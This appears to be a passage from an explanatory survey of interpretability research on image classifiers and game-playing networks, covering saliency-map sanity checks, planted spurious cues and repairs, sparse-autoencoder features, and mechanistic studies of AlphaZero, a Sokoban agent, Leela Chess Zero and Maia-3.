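An explanation of a network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps do. In one experiment they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from top to bottom, and made new heat maps at each stage. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels until it was over 95% accurate on them. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess on new ones. If a method produces much the same heat map for one of these networks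 as for a normally trained one, the map is weak evidence of what the normal network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the plain gradient discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU unit. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and involves no training.

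With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the picture itself. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the map could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation of a network that retained nothing from training.

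Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using these tests to rank methods. Several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on the tests, but their arguments are good. The tests often measure the structural similarity of two maps, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. A method that returned random speckle would do extremely well, because two patterns of speckle are unrelated. Plain gradients are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the tests.

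Parts of a faithful map may also rightly stay the same when the top layers are changed. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so the grass should stay dark on the map. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of pictures in the order of importance given by each map. In this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation identified what mattered to the network much better than plain gradients did.

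So passing the randomisation tests is weak evidence that a method is good. Failing is more informative when every layer is randomised, because intact lower layers cannot then explain why a map changed little. The tests are still used. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), for example, randomises the output layer and then the last block of two X-ray classifiers. This leaves the lower layers intact, so a map that changes little could still be faithful.

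### Looking for a cue, known or unknown

A more direct test is to plant a cue and see whether the heat maps highlight it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures of birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. All fifteen heat-map methods gave the background substantial weight. Their maps had a structural similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 with the pattern that the background alone would produce. Against a stricter standard, a map with no weight on the animal, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

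The same methods were little help in detecting wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared the heat map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were often hard to tell apart, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

These experiments tested whether a map shows a cue that the researchers already know about. In a real search, however, nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue they planted was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test a network, they added the cue to pictures it had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if its answer switched to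 the class linked to the cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

When the pictures contained the tag, the heat maps of faulty networks usually highlighted it. Unfortunately, so did those of sound networks. The table gives the similarity between plain-gradient maps and a map that marks only the tag:

| Pictures | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
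| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dog pictures, the network that ignored the tag had the heat map that more strongly suggested reliance on it. This is another reason to check any bright patch by removing the tag. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

An engineer may also have only pictures without the cue. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps of faulty and sound networks on these pictures was just 0.32 to 0.42, so the fault did leave some trace. But an engineer would not normally have a sound copy of the network for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Both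 views could be right, since a person might not notice or understand a measurable difference between two sets of maps.

Adebayo and colleagues accompanied each set of experiments with a study of what people notice. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog classifiers and rated how willing they were to recommend each one, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the network that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the heat-map method. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the network anyway.

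In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues told only some of their 200 participants that the network might rely on a planted cue. Participants who were not told gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among those who were told, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests how strongly a label's score responds to a concept the user names, such as "tag". The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but in this study they led people to reject the network only when people already knew the name of the fault.

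More recent work tries to avoid this problem by looking for the cue in the training pictures. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start with a test picture that the network got wrong. For each training picture, they calculate how the weights would change if the network learned a little more from it, and whether that change would improve or worsen the answer on the test picture. They then use gradients to find which pixels of the training picture produce this effect. They report that this reveals patch-based shortcuts that ordinary attribution methods miss. A person still has to look at the training pictures and recognise the patch as a fault.

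### Ways to repair the network

Once designers know that a network relies on a watermark, they can penalise it for paying attention to the wrong region. Someone marks the region, and training continues with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification error + λ × (sum of squared pixel scores in the marked region).

A larger λ penalises the network more heavily for responding to the watermark. This method suits cues that occupy a particular part of the image. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that heat maps can miss a network's reliance on size or colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent from the image.

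Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes how much each picture counts in training. Suppose the two common groups make up 98% of the pictures and have an average loss of 0.1, while the two rare groups make up 2% and have an average loss of 2.0. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 2.0 = 0.138, so the rare groups hardly matter. Group DRO keeps a separate weight for each group and raises it where the loss has been high. This moves the total towards 2.0, so training has to reduce the loss on the rare groups. The method fails if the network memorises the rare pictures, because their loss then falls to nearly zero, so its users also penalise large network weights to make memorising harder.

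Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using the same number of pictures from each of the four groups. It assumes that the lower layers already detect the real feature and that the last layer just gives the watermark too much weight. It is fast, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. With eight pictures in that group, the set has only 32.

Another approach removes the cue from the activations. The software takes pictures from a single class, averages the activations of a hidden layer with and without the watermark, and uses the difference between the two averages as the direction of the watermark. Call this direction v, scaled to length 1, and let z be the average activation without the watermark. A method called P-ClArC then replaces each activation a with

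a − v × (v · (a − z)).

Suppose a hidden layer has two units, one for the smile that the network should detect and one for the watermark. With activations a = (0.7, 0.9), reference point z = (0.5, 0.1) and estimated watermark direction v = (0, 1), the result is (0.7, 0.1), which removes the watermark and keeps the smile intact. If the estimated direction is wrong, say v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is about (0.24, 0.29), and most of the evidence for the smile is removed too. A related method, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty to the loss when the output responds to changes along v, instead of editing the activations.

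Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates the missing examples. An image generator alters a picture of an unsmiling face just enough for the network to classify it as smiling. A teacher, ideally a human expert, looks at the result. If the face now has a smile, the network used the right feature, and the picture is not needed. If the mouth is unchanged and the watermark has become bolder, the picture is added to the training set with the label "not smiling", because the set lacked unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. The network trains on the enlarged set. The teacher never has to name the watermark, and the method can work even if the original training data has no examples from the rare groups.

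### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

Delzer and Bender tested five of these methods on small data sets with strong cues, like those a hospital might have. Besides the red squares, they used photographs of faces. The network must detect either a smile, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue, or blond hair, with the person's sex as the cue. In Camelyon17, a set of microscope images, the network must detect breast cancer, and the cue is a difference in colour between two hospitals. Each of these data sets has a symmetric version, with the 490/10/10/490 split, and an asymmetric version, in which the cue appears in half of class A and 2% of class B. The last data set, of ovarian follicles, has a natural cue, which is size. The network must judge from a follicle's layers of cells whether it has started to grow, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

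The table gives the average group accuracy before any repair, in per cent, and the percentage points that each method added to it. The methods that need group labels had the correct ones:

| Data set | Before repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
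| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
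| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

The three methods on the right draw on techniques from explanation research, and they mostly did better than the others. Averaged over the nine rows, retraining the last layer gained about 4 percentage points, Group DRO 7, P-ClArC 11, RR-ClArC 14 and counterfactual distillation 19. Counterfactual distillation came first in six rows and second in two.

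This is fairly good evidence that techniques from explanation research can help to correct a network when data are scarce, but the test conditions probably inflated their lead over last-layer retraining and group DRO. Retraining the last layer works best on pictures that the network has not seen, but here it reused the training pictures. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair a finished one. Both methods did well in earlier studies with hundreds of pictures in the rare groups.

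Counterfactual distillation also had an advantage because its teacher was a second network trained on data without the correlation. A designer who had such data could train on them directly. A human teacher in its place would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for each set of 1,000. Delzer and Bender also helped to develop the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

Even the best repairs were incomplete. After counterfactual distillation, worst-group accuracy was still 52% or lower in four of the nine rows, about the same as guessing. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, it fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue looked realistic.

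### What a designer needs for a repair

Most of these methods mark a region, compute a direction or sort pictures into groups, so the designer must know that the watermark is the fault and which pictures have it. Delzer and Bender tried to label the pictures by grouping their heat maps with SpRAy. This worked almost perfectly for the squares, but in the symmetric smile data only 20% of the unsmiling faces they labelled as having a bold watermark had one. For four of the nine data sets, they got no usable labels.

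Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a plot. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have done the same. A repair based on poor labels can also make the network less accurate. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reduced the average group accuracy on the follicles from the uncorrected network's 72.5% to 68.8%.

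A designer also needs examples in which the cue appears without the class, or the class without the cue. Pomerleau made his own by adding and removing shapes at the edges of the road images, and counterfactual distillation automates a similar idea. But somebody must then be able to recognise the real feature in an altered picture, which is easy for a smile and hard for cancer cells.

Finally, the designer needs a test set that would reveal the fault. Ordinary held-out pictures would not, because a network that relies only on the watermark scores 98% on them. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had two pictures in each rare group, so classifying one of these pictures rightly or wrongly changed the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. If a repair has failed and the network only guesses on the four rare pictures in a symmetric set, it still has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If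 the designer tries 50 settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 1 − (15/16)^50, or about 96%.

This problem affected the results. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC's correction worked best near the bottom of the network when judged by the validation pictures, but a middle layer was better on the much larger test set. Methods with many settings to tune, such as P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, were affected most. A few extra pictures from the rare groups might therefore help a designer more than a better repair method.

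### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults are usually simpler than natural ones. Researchers tend to plant one very strong cue that they can easily describe, whereas a natural fault may combine several weak cues, as in the X-rays from different hospitals. The networks in these experiments are also often small. Delzer and Bender used only ResNet-18, a modest convolutional network, and trained it from scratch on at most about a thousand pictures. Current systems usually start from far larger networks trained on varied data. According to Bender and colleagues, these can also pick up irrelevant cues, such as differences between scanners. The best repair for them may be different, however.

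Failure on a planted cue is therefore more informative than success. A method that can't find a planted hospital tag will probably do no better with a subtle natural cue, but one that finds the tag may still miss the subtle cue, as the results for the blurred background suggest.

The follicle data are a small check on whether the results carry over to natural faults. Retraining the last layer was the weakest method overall, but it came second on these data, 1.2 points behind counterfactual distillation. This could be because the cue was natural, or because the smallest group had 93 training pictures instead of eight. With about 150 test pictures, the 1.2-point gap may amount to only one or two pictures.

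Researchers also do not know everything about a network in which they have planted a fault. When Delzer and Bender looked for the sex of the person in the blond-hair data, the heat maps often grouped by background colour instead. In the cancer images, they sometimes grouped by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Delzer and Bender had planted neither cue and had no labels to test whether the networks depended on them. One experiment in *MIMM-X* deals with this by planting one correlation in chest X-rays and controlling for two others that may occur naturally.

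*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of studying a fault that nobody planted. It describes an attention head, one of the parts that control how a vision transformer mixes patches of an image, that focused on text in the corner of 62% of clinical chest X-rays. Disabling this head and two similar ones made no detectable difference to the network's output. The paper concludes that information about the text had spread too widely through the network for disabling these heads to remove it. But the result would have been the same if the output had never depended on the text. If the researchers had planted the text in the training images of one class, they could have confirmed that the network relied on it before testing whether these heads were the cause.

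## Reverse-engineering image classifiers and game players

A heat map shows where in a picture the evidence for a label may be, but not what the network computes from it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer that computation from the network's units and connections. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. By its definition, people understand a network's decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanism to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as changing its behaviour. This standard is demanding but close to what a designer needs.

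### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Researchers apply four main tools to image classifiers, game players and robot policies. One is the probe, a small model, often a weighted sum, that they train to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell from one layer of a chess network whether the king is safe, that layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites networks that encode properties of language that their task does not require.

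The other three tools change something inside the network and let the calculation continue. Ablation removes a part, usually by setting its activation to zero or an average value. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same part produces for a different input. Steering pushes the activations in a direction that researchers think represents some property.

The toy network with 15 parameters shows the difference. With a left pixel of 0.8 and a right pixel of 0.2, its first two hidden units have activations of 0.6 and 0, and it gives a probability of 0.88 that the left pixel is brighter. Swapping the pixels changes the activations to 0 and 0.6. Patching the new value of the first unit into the original calculation lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. Patching the second unit instead lowers it only to 0.83. So for this pair of images, the output depends mostly on the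 first unit. Steering the first unit upwards by 0.3 raises the probability to 0.98.

An intervention like this shows that a part affects the output, but several accounts of what the part does can fit the same effect. If disabling a unit lowers the score for "horse", the unit might detect horses or grass, or it might raise the scores of all animals. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the proposed function in advance and predict which other quantities should change and which should not.

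When disabling part of a network has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because later parts can partly compensate. That is another possible reason why disabling three attention heads that focused on text in chest X-rays made no detectable difference.

### From single units to sparse autoencoders

Early researchers mostly studied image classifiers one unit at a time. They found that units in the first layers respond to simple patterns and units in later layers to more complex ones, including whole objects. They then traced how units work together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as an interpretable property that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve. A circuit is a set of features, linked by weights, that performs a task, such as combining curves into a more complex shape.

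This approach ran into two difficulties. First, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that a unit responding strongly to one kind of object is not necessarily important for recognising it. Second, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, much as one of ALVINN's hidden units supported turns in either direction.

A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across many units. Suppose a layer with two units, whose activations may be negative, must represent fur, wheels and leaves. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

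- fur: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
- leaves: (−0.5, −0.87)

A picture with only fur produces the activations (1, 0). A later unit can check for a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the results. This gives 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. If fur and wheels appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for fur and wheels each give only 0.5. The arrangement works well when few features are present at once, but neither of the two units that encode the features has a meaning of its own.

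A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In the version that Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to an aircraft classifier, the two steps are

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

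and training minimises

mean of (x̂ − x)² + λ × mean of |z|.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, so a few active entries must reconstruct each x. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Another version drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Neither objective measures whether a person would recognise the features.

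Sharma's classifier identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder expanded 768 activations into 8,192 features and preserved 99.8% of the variation in the originals. Some features were easy to interpret, such as one for the struts between a biplane's wings. Another responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. Sharma tested eight features by setting each to zero and comparing the effect with that of removing a random feature. Sharma also blurred the relevant part of the picture. The evidence for a label was often spread over several features and parts of the picture. Sharma chose the eight features partly because they were easy to interpret, so they are not a typical sample.

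### Tests of features in image classifiers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on a much larger sample, about 6,600 features that researchers labelled by hand, from every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers also rated how interpretable features and raw units were, without knowing which was which, and 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features clearer than the raw units in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included some that responded to the space between two objects.

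The researchers then traced circuits through these features. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in the early layers responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and one that responded only to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. To test such circuits, they measured how much of a label's score remained when only the chosen parts kept their normal activations. The table gives the percentages, averaged over circuits of different sizes, for an ordinary classifier (ViT) and two transformers trained in other ways:

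| Parts kept | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected units | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The random-circuit baseline shows that a circuit could preserve a quarter of the score without explaining anything. The selected features preserved far more of the score than that, and more than selected units did.

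This method can also help to remove a shortcut. In the ImageNet collection, freight cars are often covered in graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature. The researchers disabled a similar feature in each of seven classes, then tested how well the network could tell pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading cue. The average area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analysed all the training pictures in each class reached 0.917, whereas this one needed only one picture per class. But earlier research had already identified the shortcuts in these seven classes, and the experiments with planted faults suggest that finding an unknown cue is much harder.

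Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more sceptical about these features. They had one model write captions for small squares of each picture. A language model then read the captions for five pictures that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. It used this description to predict how strongly other pictures would activate the feature. Each feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

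Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and picture collection, the autoencoders preserved between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average score for their features ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one combination reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions contained some information. Other common measures of feature quality mostly disagreed with this score and with each other.

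Part of the problem may be the captions, which leave out much of what is in a picture. Chiaburu and colleagues also tested people on two features, one for branches and one for water. People averaged 0.51 and 0.63, below the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. These results do not contradict the earlier ratings, because features can be clearer than raw units and still be hard to describe well enough to predict.

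One reason is that researchers usually name a feature after the pictures that activate it most, and those pictures tend to share several properties. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two features that respond to nearly the same pictures and regions, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell such features apart, they change the feature's activation and use an image decoder to turn the result back into a picture. If h is the original set of activations, z the feature's activation and w its direction, the new activations are

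h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w.

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Gu and colleagues tested whether these altered pictures help by asking a language model which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features from one of the two networks they studied:

| Evidence given to the language model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
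|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating pictures | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongly activating and altered pictures | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating pictures | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The altered pictures helped a little with birds and cars, but not with the more varied ImageNet categories. Adding ordinary pictures that barely activate the feature helped more, and these are easier to obtain. Even with the best evidence, the language model was wrong about a quarter of the time.

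Researchers can also compare features with concepts that people have labelled. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Klotz and colleagues that did this for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The study found benefits in using human labels to guide the features. Such comparisons make a feature's meaning easier to check, but they cover only the concepts that people have labelled.

Designers often adapt a trained classifier to a new task, and would like to know which of its features survive. Sharma's aircraft classifier began as an ImageNet network, so its feature for biplane struts may have developed during the adaptation. This is uncertain because Sharma trained the autoencoder only on the adapted network. Comparing features before and after adaptation would also require a control, because individual features can differ between autoencoders trained independently, as Hu and colleagues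 point out.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is convenient for this research because players have names for many concepts and strong programs can check any position. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that followed AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human concepts and its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They probed different layers at different stages of training. The bishop pair, for example, was clearest late in training and in the middle to late layers. These results show that AlphaZero's activations contain information people would recognise, but they do not show how it chooses a move.

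Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. When AlphaZero searches, it compares its preferred sequence of moves with inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in its activations that separates the two:

minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for positions at the same depth in the preferred and inferior sequences. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. Each such direction is a candidate for a concept that explains the choice.

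Most candidates were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions, training it on some examples and testing it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they removed concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from the activations for human games as from those for AlphaZero's own games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 175 of every 10,000 candidates. A concept that passes both filters could still be familiar to some players if it seldom came up in the 17,184 positions that represented human play.

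Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. In one position where most players would capture on the kingside with a rook, AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from the usual principles.

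The study tested only four grandmasters, before and after training, so practice with such puzzles could explain some of the gain. The researchers had better evidence for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when they trained it on examples of a concept than when they trained it on random positions. The grandmasters also learned from examples, and nobody put the concepts into words for them. Learning this way may be enough for an expert who wants to play better, but it would not tell a regulator or investigator why the system made a particular move.

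### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from reward on 10 × 10 boards. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps some activations from one step to the next. An earlier study found that it solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first picture repeatedly before having to move, which suggested it was using the extra time to plan.

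The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these channels represent future paths. For example, a high activation in one square of a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. Clearing the memory of these 59 channels at each step, while letting the network recompute them from the latest picture, reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the greater number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

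They also altered the activations to produce a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the channels for the player's own path. The second figure is probably lower because the player's path matters only when the player is not pushing a box, and they did not exclude cases where it was.

Because the channels are readable, the researchers could read part of the planning method from the weights:

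1. Some weights start a path at each box and each target.
2. Others extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path and then travel back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can form.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the others.

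This is one of the most complete accounts of how a trained game player works, though the researchers could not label 21 of the channels. They found similar patterns in four other networks trained separately. The account also let them extend the system to a much larger board, where paths tend to fade before they are complete. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network solved a level of 40 × 40 squares without further training. One level is not enough to show how reliable the change is.

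### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally searches through possible continuations, but its policy network has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess even without this search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network alone relies only on rules of thumb or also computes future moves.

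The network is a transformer with 15 layers and separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each solution has at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

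For the first test, they changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's choice was affected but the weaker network's hardly was. They then used activation patching to copy the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position into the original. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability.

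In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The first move's destination and the altered square also had large effects at some depths, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. So h4 affected the decision to play the knight to g6, although the rook would not reach h4 until two moves later.

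The second test concerned attention heads, which move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's destination square to the first move's destination square. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks, which may help the network compute what a piece could do from a future square.

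Finally, a probe identified the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Together, the three results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. They do not show how often it does so, because the researchers chose difficult puzzles that it had solved. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences of moves, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

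### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same network and found that looking ahead does not guarantee the right move. They used the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and passes the activations to the output stage. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped there. In a tournament between these shortened versions, ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer, and 2,268 for the whole network.

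In some puzzles, Leela ranked the right move first after a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues, who call these forgotten puzzles, used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of Leela that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

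When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles, the results resembled those for solved puzzles, which suggests that look-ahead had not failed in these positions and that the middle layer had not found the move by luck. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single connection in layer 12 mattered more than removing all the head's other connections. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

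The researchers suspected that the final layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score properties such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated the average change in such a score over all legal moves,

Σ (probability of the move) × (score after the move − score before it).

Suppose a safe move raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 30. If a layer gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises to 15. In Leela, the earlier layers favoured attacking moves, and the later ones increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

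To test whether this shift caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues used positions from ordinary play to calculate which direction in the activations increased the emphasis on safety. They then steered the network the opposite way. The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats near the end of the network, recovered about 6,200 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles (71.7%). On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

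This is good evidence that a tendency towards safe play contributes to the errors. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved, so steering does more than uncover hidden solutions. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive generally would probably help it solve them even if it made ordinary play worse. The researchers cannot explain in detail how the network implements the tendency, and they tested its causes in only one network.

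Going by the figures for the separate set, only about 450 of its 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, while the network solved 88.6%. Still, the forgotten puzzles clearly show why knowing a mechanism may not be enough to predict what a network will do. Someone who had read only about Leela's look-ahead might reasonably have expected it to find a checkmate two moves away, but about half of the forgotten puzzles that end in checkmate are checkmates in two.

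### Mechanisms under changed conditions

A mechanism may also work differently in conditions that researchers have not examined. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players. One of its inputs is a rating, so the same network can imitate a weak or a strong player. Litman disabled each of its 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500, and calculated the average depth of the computation as

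Σ (layer number × effect of the head) / Σ (effect of the head).

As the rating increased, this average rose by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and it also rose for every other type of move he measured. Because the average shifted while the weights stayed the same, a circuit that researchers locate at one setting may be partly in different layers at another.

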